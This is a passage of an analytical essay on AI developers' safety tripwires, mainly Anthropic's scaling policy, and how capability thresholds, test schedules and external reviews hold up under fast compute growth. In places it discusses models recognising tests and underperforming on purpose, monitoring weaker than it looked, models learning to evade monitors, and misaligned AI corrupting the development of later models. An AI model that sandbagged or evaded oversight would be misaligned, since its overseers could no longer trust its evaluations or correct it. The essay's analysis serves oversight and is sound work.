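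Taken literally, 2.53 is on the safe side of 2.8. Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3, and the arithmetic supports that. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. The upper line had a different problem. With the control group at 25%, a perfect score from everyone using the model would have given a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached 5. (Anthropic's alternative line was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too.)

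The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 crossed the alarm line on one set of long tasks and scored in the inconclusive range on the other. The multiple-choice test was uninformative because the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already beaten the experts on it. Specialists who tested Opus 4 found that it substantially increased risk at some steps towards a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

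Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. That requirement led the company to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had still not determined whether the model needed them, and that such decisions take longer as models approach a threshold. A rule that required proof of danger would have let Anthropic release Opus 4 with only the older protections. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 1.70 in the planning trial and stayed at ASL-2.

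The new safeguards included classifiers, models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems, which would make large files such as a model's weights harder to steal. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to have these safeguards ready for its next top model, so it did not halt. It reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

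Outside contractors did much of the testing, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and no outsider could have overruled them. Later events make their caution look sensible, though they don't show that Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had since seen concerning results in biological trials and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

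### How growth can outrun the tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy also specified how often to test. The company would test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a safety buffer of a sixfold rise in effective compute between the test threshold and the real danger. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, training could continue during testing.

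In the worst case, a model falls just short of the test threshold and the next test comes after a fourfold rise. That test goes off, but the model is already two-thirds of the way to the danger level, and a further rise of $6/4 = 1.5$ times would take it there. How long this takes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows by a factor $G$ each year, a rise by a factor $k$ takes

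$$12\,\frac{\ln k}{\ln G}\ \text{months}$$

Anthropic has estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, and two years of that growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold.

| Growth per year | Fourfold rise (test interval) | Sixfold rise (whole buffer) | Time left after a late alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-fold | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2.4 months | 3.1 months | 0.7 months |

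Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, which is shorter than 1.4 months but longer than 0.7. At the faster rate, a model in training could become dangerous while people were still checking whether the alarm was real. Pausing training during every test would solve this, but few developers would want to pause several times a year.

The same reasoning gives a limit on speed. Let $\tau$ be the number of months between tests, $d$ the number of months it takes to get a result and act on it, and $B$ the buffer. The model stays inside the buffer if

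$$G^{(\tau+d)/12} \le B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G_{\max} = B^{\,12/(\tau+d)}$$

With a sixfold buffer, a test every three months and one month to respond, the fastest tolerable growth is $6^{3}$, or 216-fold a year. With six months between tests, it falls to about 22-fold, which is slower than Anthropic's estimate of past growth. The six-month case matters because the 2025 policy called for retesting after six calendar months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, which Anthropic had no good way to measure.

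This is a better basis for a rate threshold than a round number because it depends on how quickly people can test and respond. Its weak point is the buffer, since Anthropic only aimed for sixfold and nobody has shown that dangerous abilities emerge gradually enough for a buffer of that size to give warning. A developer can also raise the limit by testing more often. The 2023 policy suggested testing after every twofold rise at higher safety levels. At 1,000-fold growth, that would mean a new test every 1.2 months, so month-long rounds of testing would run almost back to back.

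The buffer also covers only the time needed for testing, and building the safeguards takes much longer. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 measures in September 2023 and activated them 20 months later. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise about 370-fold in that time. Anthropic could perhaps have finished sooner if necessary, but no plausible buffer would have covered the difference. A developer has to start on the safeguards long before a test detects a dangerous capability, or be willing to stop when one does.

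### Mythos Preview: a delay in release only

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. About two months later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

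This was a much looser tripwire than the one for ASL-3. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no threshold for hacking, because the company thought the right threshold and safeguards were still unclear. The company promised only to keep assessing the ability and to consider tiered access or phased release, and it did roughly that with Mythos Preview. The restriction was a judgement about one model, and outsiders could not have worked out from the policy which test result would lead to it. The leap in hacking ability seems to have been at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but concluded that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

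Development continued throughout. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that by mid-July the company had Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it called Model 2. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored well above Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

Whether delaying a release is enough depends on the danger. A delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws before criminals can use the model to exploit them. It does very little to stop AI from speeding up AI research beyond anyone's ability to control it, unless it also covers internal use. Amodei counts the Mythos delay among the safety measures that cost Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

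### How tripwires wear out

A rule-out test is useful only while models do badly on it. A high score doesn't show that a model is safe, and it often doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because the developer deliberately made the test easier than the real task. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, maxed out the tests that Anthropic had used to show that its models could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not replace one.

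In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and questioned the use of staff surveys. Surveys can pick up things that benchmarks miss, but an AI company's employees have a stake in the answer, and outsiders cannot rerun the survey. According to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated by August, and the company rated the risk as "low" with noticeably less conviction.

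Harder tests are possible but slow to build. If a developer wants 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, and has two people attempt each one to establish its difficulty, the attempts take 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time expert. Hiring more experts shortens the wait, but models may still master the tasks before the test is ready or soon after. Measuring time horizons has the same problem.

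Saturation is especially awkward for a rule like Anthropic's, which treats a model as dangerous unless tests show otherwise. When no test can show otherwise, every new model counts as having crossed the threshold. That is tolerable if the safeguard is ready and easy to adopt. But if the rule requires a halt, the developer has to stop whether or not the model is dangerous, and it will be tempted to accept weaker evidence or soften the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on periodic risk reports and external reviews, and the company has dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

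Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. A model might then behave better than usual, which would spoil a test of its alignment, or do worse on purpose, which would spoil a test of its abilities. Anthropic raised the second possibility in its 2023 policy as a problem for ASL-4 models. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that test recognition might have weakened the alignment results. The August risk report lists test recognition as a limitation, along with hidden abilities and the chance that abilities change suddenly with scale. Of these, a sudden change would damage the test schedule most, because a single jump could use up the whole buffer between two tests.

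The "then" half of the commitment can also fail, and a tripwire that goes off on time doesn't help much if the safeguard behind it is flawed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### METR's October review and how long an assurance lasts

Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk has become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report, which covered models as of July 15, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

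METR reviewed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

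The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. These limits are a reason for caution about their agreement that the risk was low. Their criticisms are easier to trust, since Anthropic had an incentive to dispute them and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

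An assurance based on limited capability expires as capability grows. If a model's effective compute is a factor of $M$ below the dangerous level and grows by a factor of $G$ per year, the assurance lasts $12 \ln M / \ln G$ months. Going from 35-fold to 1,000-fold annual growth roughly halves that time. METR published the review on October 20, a little over three months after the date the report covered. In that time, effective compute would rise 2.6-fold at the slower rate and 6.3-fold at the faster one. The 6.3-fold rise is larger than the entire buffer in the 2023 policy. These figures are illustrations, since outsiders don't know Anthropic's actual growth in effective compute. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

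Faster reviews tend to be shallower. By September 1, METR had already published an assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. A deeper review of the July models, based on extensive non-public data, came out on November 5, almost four months after those models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

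Safeguards could provide longer-lasting assurance. If monitoring reliably caught dangerous behaviour, a model could become somewhat more capable without becoming much more dangerous, at least until it learned to evade the monitors. But METR found monitoring weaker than it had appeared, so Anthropic cannot yet rely on it to replace the assurance it loses as its models improve.

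## Anthropic's rule: two years of progress in one

Most of Anthropic's tripwires are level thresholds, but one is a rate threshold, the clearest any developer has published. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic originally set it at two years of average progress in one year. The company reworded the threshold three times in 2026 and announced in November that it had met it.

### Thirty-five-fold, squared

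Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024, reasoning that AI able to advance its own development could bring rapid, unpredictable progress and outpace Anthropic's ability to evaluate and address new risks. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when its abilities rose to the level needed to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It would reach AI R&D-5, which was defined by the rate of progress, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

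Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) put a number on "dramatic". AI would reach the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average year by multiplying three factors:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

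The 4.2 is the annual growth factor for the raw compute used to train frontier models, and the 2.8 is the annual gain from more efficient algorithms. Anthropic took both from published research. The 3 is the gain from improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. Because growth compounds, two average years give $35^2 = 1{,}225$, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

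More generally, a year in which effective compute grows by a factor of $G$ is worth

$$m = \frac{\ln G}{\ln 35}$$

average years. A 70-fold year sounds like a doubling of the pace, but it is worth only 1.2 average years.

The informal factor of 3 strongly affects the threshold because the calculation squares it. If the true factor was 2, the baseline falls to about 24-fold and the threshold to about 550-fold. If it was 4, the baseline rises to 47-fold and the threshold to about 2,200-fold. The error would largely cancel if Anthropic misjudged the later year in the same way, but that is hard to rely on because nobody had measured the factor properly.

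Another problem with the definition was that Anthropic would have needed to know the effective compute of the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor. The numerical test also did not depend on why progress had sped up. If raw compute had grown 147-fold in a year instead of 4.2-fold, the total would have reached 1,225-fold without any help from AI researchers.

Anthropic was worried about nearly the opposite case, in which AI can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build data centres. If raw compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, doubling the overall speed of progress would require combined annual growth from the other two factors to rise from 8.4-fold to about 290-fold. Software progress would then have to run about 2.7 times as fast as before, not just twice as fast.

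Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds without measuring the rate of progress. It only had to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This worked until models became good enough to pass that test.

A model that reached AI R&D-5 would have needed at least enough security to stop a state from stealing its weights. Anthropic would also have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic had to stop only if its safeguards were not ready, and could otherwise continue at 1,000-fold a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published in May, kept the same thresholds and safeguards.

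### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

The first version of the policy included the promise to stop. Anthropic, as quoted by PC Gamer, wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer contains this promise.

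Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a pause by one might not reduce it. If Anthropic stopped, developers with weak protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also identifies this as the company's main justification.

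Critics thought Anthropic had given up a safety promise once it became burdensome. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* says, "A voluntary brake works only while the driver consents." This is true, but it was equally true of the earlier versions, since Anthropic could always rewrite its own policy. Version 2.1 explicitly allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

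So the old commitment was never unconditional. What changed is who benefits from uncertainty. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to assume the worst when tests were inconclusive. The newer policy has two commitments to delay, both of which depend on evidence about competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.
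- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It would then have to use its best judgement, with no duty to delay. The newer policy therefore mostly leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is uncertain, whereas uncertainty used to be a reason to take precautions. This seems a more serious objection than that the commitment to delay is voluntary, because Anthropic could have kept its old default and added a narrower exception for reckless competitors.

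Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that dramatically accelerates research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even states could not steal the model, that malicious insiders (up to the chief executive) could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had trained dangerous goals into it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic's own plan is a list of projects, such as ambitious security research, logging all critical development work, and having AI search those logs for problems. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built one part of this plan, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target date. But Anthropic says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

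Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold in the same rewrite. Two weeks earlier, it had written that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The replacement threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems and enough skill to sabotage them. Anthropic believes several of its past models would already meet this threshold, so its argument for those models is now about how large the risk is rather than whether they cross it.

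### What exactly has to double?

Version 3.0 kept the rate threshold but worded it more loosely, as the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The definition no longer mentioned effective compute or the figures of 35 and 1,000.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems become more capable at twice the rate or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, effective April 2, 2026, Anthropic specified aggregate capabilities and rejected the productivity reading. It described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean something like 81-fold growth. It adds that doubling an input, such as researchers'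 productivity, does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Under Anthropic's version 3.1 there are two ways to meet the threshold:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that did all their work for $5 billion would presumably count.
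- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that continuing the trend could bring even greater acceleration.

The replacement test sets a threshold for AI capability, which makes it a useful addition to measuring the rate of progress. It could identify AI that is able to take over the research before anyone has seen its effect on the pace of progress. It is also extremely demanding, because a model that replaced every junior researcher but no senior ones would fail it.

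The acceleration test fixed the problem of extra chips by excluding surges in progress that come from more compute or staff. But it also made the threshold harder to check. The baseline is now the speed at which AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe, rather than a historical average that outsiders could at least argue about.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

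Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get a system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) under the new policy. Its results were close enough to the threshold to show how much the decision depends on judgement.

Anthropic started with the trend in AECI, its internal capability index. It calculated the index using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The trend included only Anthropic models that had advanced the company's own frontier. Anthropic fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from there to Mythos Preview, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the three preceding models and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

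A twofold threshold falls inside that range. The fits also depend on very few points. If the break comes at the model just before Mythos Preview, the entire later line is the step between two models. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score had large error bars, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks would have changed it. Anthropic checked that the ratio was fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It concluded that its capabilities had bent upwards, but that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration. It gave four reasons:

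1. The people behind the identifiable gains said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
2. The slope reflects work done with earlier models, so it cannot reveal what Mythos Preview will contribute.
3. Staff reported large productivity gains, but these do not convert one-for-one into faster progress.
4. Early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic followed them up. Some of the apparent discoveries turned out to be good execution of a human's plan.

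The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic could substantiate them least in public because the research is secret, though it gave external reviewers more detail. Researchers may also underrate how much AI helped them, but it would be surprising if they had all overlooked a decisive contribution. The fourth reason is informative but one-sided. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up claims of large contributions, and nobody seems to have looked as hard for contributions that people had missed.

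The point about earlier models is weak, because if weaker models had already accelerated research, a stronger one should accelerate it more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also noticed this and considered it a minor to moderate problem with the assessment.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so. Replacing an entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than the policy's, so a "no" is evidence that the model cannot replace the whole research staff, but a "yes" would have revealed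 little about either test in version 3.1.

The verdict rested mainly on everyday experience. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, watched how they worked, and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In one of the mistakes described in the system card, the model finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, which it labelled "grind". Most of them repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, which a competent junior researcher wouldn't do.

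These failures are good evidence against full replacement but weaker evidence against acceleration, because a tool with terrible judgement can still save its users a lot of time. In an outside partner's test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it was overconfident and tested its hypotheses poorly. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

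### What a real fourfold gain would imply

The most contested number in the system card came from another staff survey, in which technical employees estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's own experience. It also estimated that the overall progress multiplier was below two, and that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to bring the multiplier to two.

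Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that these claims do not fit together. It takes "four times more productive" literally: Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having all its technical staff do everything four times faster without them, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration. It then estimates the effect on progress, with the compute available for experiments held fixed:

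$$\text{speed of AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $L$ is the serial labour acceleration. The exponent is below one because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. The two-thirds is the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. With $L = 4$, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast. By Redwood's estimate, overall progress doubles in speed at $L \approx 5.3$, which is only slightly above what the survey reported and far below 40.

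The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The answer changes a lot over that range:

| Exponent | Speed of progress if staff are 4 times faster | Staff speedup needed for twice the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

At the top of the range, a real fourfold gain would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. A 40-fold gain would be necessary only if the exponent were about 0.25, which is below Redwood's range. Anthropic may have good internal evidence that experiments are this much of a bottleneck, but it did not publish its model.

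Anthropic is right that productivity does not convert one-for-one into progress, but Redwood already assumes this. They disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress and about what the survey measured. Redwood doubts that staff were four times as fast in the sense Redwood uses. It guesses, with low confidence, that they were about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. So Redwood did not think Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold either. It objected that the most direct public evidence on the question was a survey whose wording Anthropic had not published and whose result would be alarming if true.

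People can report a fourfold gain for ordinary reasons without being worth four people. If AI makes the coding half of someone's job ten times faster and does nothing for the other half, the whole job takes 55% as long, a gain of only 1.8 times. People also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) estimated from their code output that AI had more than doubled their productivity. The range was 2.33 to 2.66 times in a version of the model where AI helps more with unimportant code. METR warned that AI-written code may be wordier, that some of it may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code, and that researchers may write some of it because it is fun. If a gain of that size were a true serial acceleration, Redwood's formula would put overall progress at 1.4 to 1.5 times the normal speed.

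The formula also shows why the wording of version 3.1 matters. Doubling every researcher's speed would multiply the pace of AI progress by only about 1.3. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold at a staff speedup of two under the productivity reading, but would need a speedup of more than five under the reading it chose. Anthropic's reading fits the danger better, because the danger comes from capabilities advancing faster than safeguards, but the productivity reading would have given a much earlier warning.

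### The July revision and the November announcement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, changed the acceleration test again. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could follow.

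Anthropic changed the wording because the earlier version handled one case badly. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year. The easy ideas have since run out, so it would now rise by only 4 points a year without AI, but with AI it rises by 9. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast as it would be without AI, which meets version 3.1's threshold. But it is slightly slower than before, and well short of the minimum of 20 points a year that version 3.4 requires. Anthropic argues that such a steady trend could well continue, with AI's help offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

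That is a reasonable argument if the danger is runaway growth. The change also made the rule match how Anthropic was already applying it. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company had treated a steady capability trend as good evidence against AI-driven acceleration. That inference does not follow under version 3.1 but does under version 3.4. But under the newer version, AI could do most of Anthropic's research, with people understanding less and less of it, without meeting the acceleration test. Only the replacement test would cover that case, and it requires AI to be able to do all of the research.

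| Version | Rate that meets the threshold | Compared with | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Two years' growth in effective compute in one, about 1,000-fold | Average of 2018 to 2024 | Not in the numerical test |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of "AI progress" in one | 2018 to 2024 | A model must be able to cause it |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate in aggregate capabilities | Expected rate without AI's help | AI must plausibly be a substantial cause |
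| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double the rate in aggregate capabilities | Expected rate without AI's help, and the fastest extended past rate | AI must plausibly be a substantial cause, with more acceleration likely |

Anthropic explained in the July changelog that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems with little or no human work), and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The later versions are easier to defend as descriptions of what Anthropic fears, but harder for outsiders to apply. Repeated revision also lets critics say that Anthropic moves the threshold whenever it gets close, although the company did not stay below the July version for long.

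Version 3.4 was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page, and by then the company had decided that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through amendments to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. In an earlier amendment, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the one filed on November 10, it stated that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

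Zinner notes that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy has covered expected as well as observed acceleration since 2025, when it used the word "projected". Acting on a forecast is sensible when a warning would otherwise come late, but it makes the determination nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because it depends on models that only Anthropic has seen or that do not exist yet.

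Under the 2025 policy, reaching this threshold would have required Anthropic to have protection against theft by states before it could train or deploy the model. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to slow down just because it has met the threshold. Once a specific model crosses it, any significantly redacted risk report covering that model must go through external review, and the commitments to delay apply if the evidence about competitors supports them. That evidence is hard to get because competitors also keep their unreleased models secret.

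### Where the "two" comes from

Anthropic's stated concern is that AI could advance faster than people can evaluate and address the risks. That is a reason to have some limit, but the specific number would have to be based on how fast people can do that work. Anthropic has never published a calculation showing that progress becomes dangerous at twice the normal speed.

Anthropic's own testing schedules imply a limit below two years of progress in one. Testing every three months allowed growth of up to 216-fold a year, or 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 pace, and testing every six months allowed about 22-fold, or 0.9 times that pace. Both figures depend on the sixfold safety buffer, which Anthropic later dropped because it could not predict buffers with confidence, but they still come from the best available argument based on safety.

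Anthropic's other rationale is that the threshold should trigger early in a feedback loop, before AI research accelerates to an extreme degree. But a loop is under way only if each speedup leads to a larger one, and a single speed can't show that. A developer whose pace over three model generations was 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 times the baseline would probably be in a loop while still below the threshold, whereas one that jumped to 2.2 and stayed there would be above it but probably not in a loop. The clause about further acceleration addresses this directly, and it would make sense with a lower speed threshold or none.

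The most practical defence of a threshold of two is that smaller accelerations are too hard to detect. This has some merit, but the Mythos Preview estimates ran from 1.86 to 4.3, so Anthropic could not reliably detect a doubling either. Two looks like a round number that sounds dramatic and comes before the worst of what Anthropic fears. It is reasonable to demand an explanation from a developer at that point, but not to assume that 1.8 is safe. Anthropic seems to partly agree. It has written since February that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, but it had not added any as of version 3.4.

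## Other acceleration thresholds: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside researchers

Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal speed of progress. Others have chosen three or five times, and some have set no number. These multiples refer to different kinds of progress over different periods, so a higher one isn't necessarily more permissive.

### Davidson's threefold threshold

The proposal with the most explicit reasoning is *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought. It proposes treating AI as very dangerous once the AI could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress means improvements that don't come from more computing power, such as better training algorithms, prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds.

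Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months. At three times the pace it halves every four months, so in one year the gain from training algorithms alone is

$$2^3 = 8$$

Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without extra training compute, except that the starting point would be AI that is already extremely capable. Prompting, scaffolds and other software would also improve three times as fast, and the pace might soon rise further.

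Davidson worries about software in particular because dependence on compute currently restrains competition. Developers have to wait for new chips and for investors' money. They also know roughly how much compute their rivals own, so they can rule out a rival secretly racing ahead. Very fast software progress would remove both restraints.

Davidson estimates that tripling the pace would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. A simple model gives a similar figure. If AI takes over a share $a$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by

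$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

If AI works ten times as fast as people, a threefold speedup requires $a$ to be 74%. But this ignores the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Redwood Research assumes an exponent of 0.55 for that bottleneck. Under that assumption, staff would have to work 7.4 times as fast to triple algorithmic progress, so AI would have to take over at least 86% of their work. "More than 75%" therefore seems reasonable, and perhaps a little low.

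Because three times is already too dangerous, Davidson wants developers to act on either of two earlier signs:

- **Observed acceleration.** The developer makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the reason. Davidson chose such a long stretch so that a lucky streak would be less likely to trigger it. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's progress in six months is enough.
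- **Research ability.** AI can do many research tasks by itself, enough that it might soon triple the pace. A developer could test a model on ten tasks and argue that a model that fails more than half of them won't significantly accelerate progress.

A developer that sees three years' progress in 18 months should pause at least temporarily while it works out whether AI was the cause. Controlled trials and staff surveys could help. If a model passes the task test but the developer doubts the model could speed up research much, Davidson suggests giving a few employees access and measuring the effect on their work. A developer that then decides to continue should revisit the decision every month for six months.

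Once either sign appears, the developer should stop development unless it has strong protections. Its security must withstand a well-resourced state and the developer's own best models. It needs enough alignment work, containment and monitoring to guarantee that misaligned AI isn't corrupting the development of its successors. A responsible outside organisation must also approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to speed up. Davidson gives somewhat lower priority to a self-imposed speed limit, based on how fast the developer could advance while its testing and oversight kept up. A developer could exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

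Unlike Anthropic's current rule, this is a real commitment to slow down, but the number is still a judgement. Davidson's arithmetic shows that three times the old pace is very fast, not that safeguards which work at 2.5 times would fail at three. The proposed speed limit avoids that problem.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

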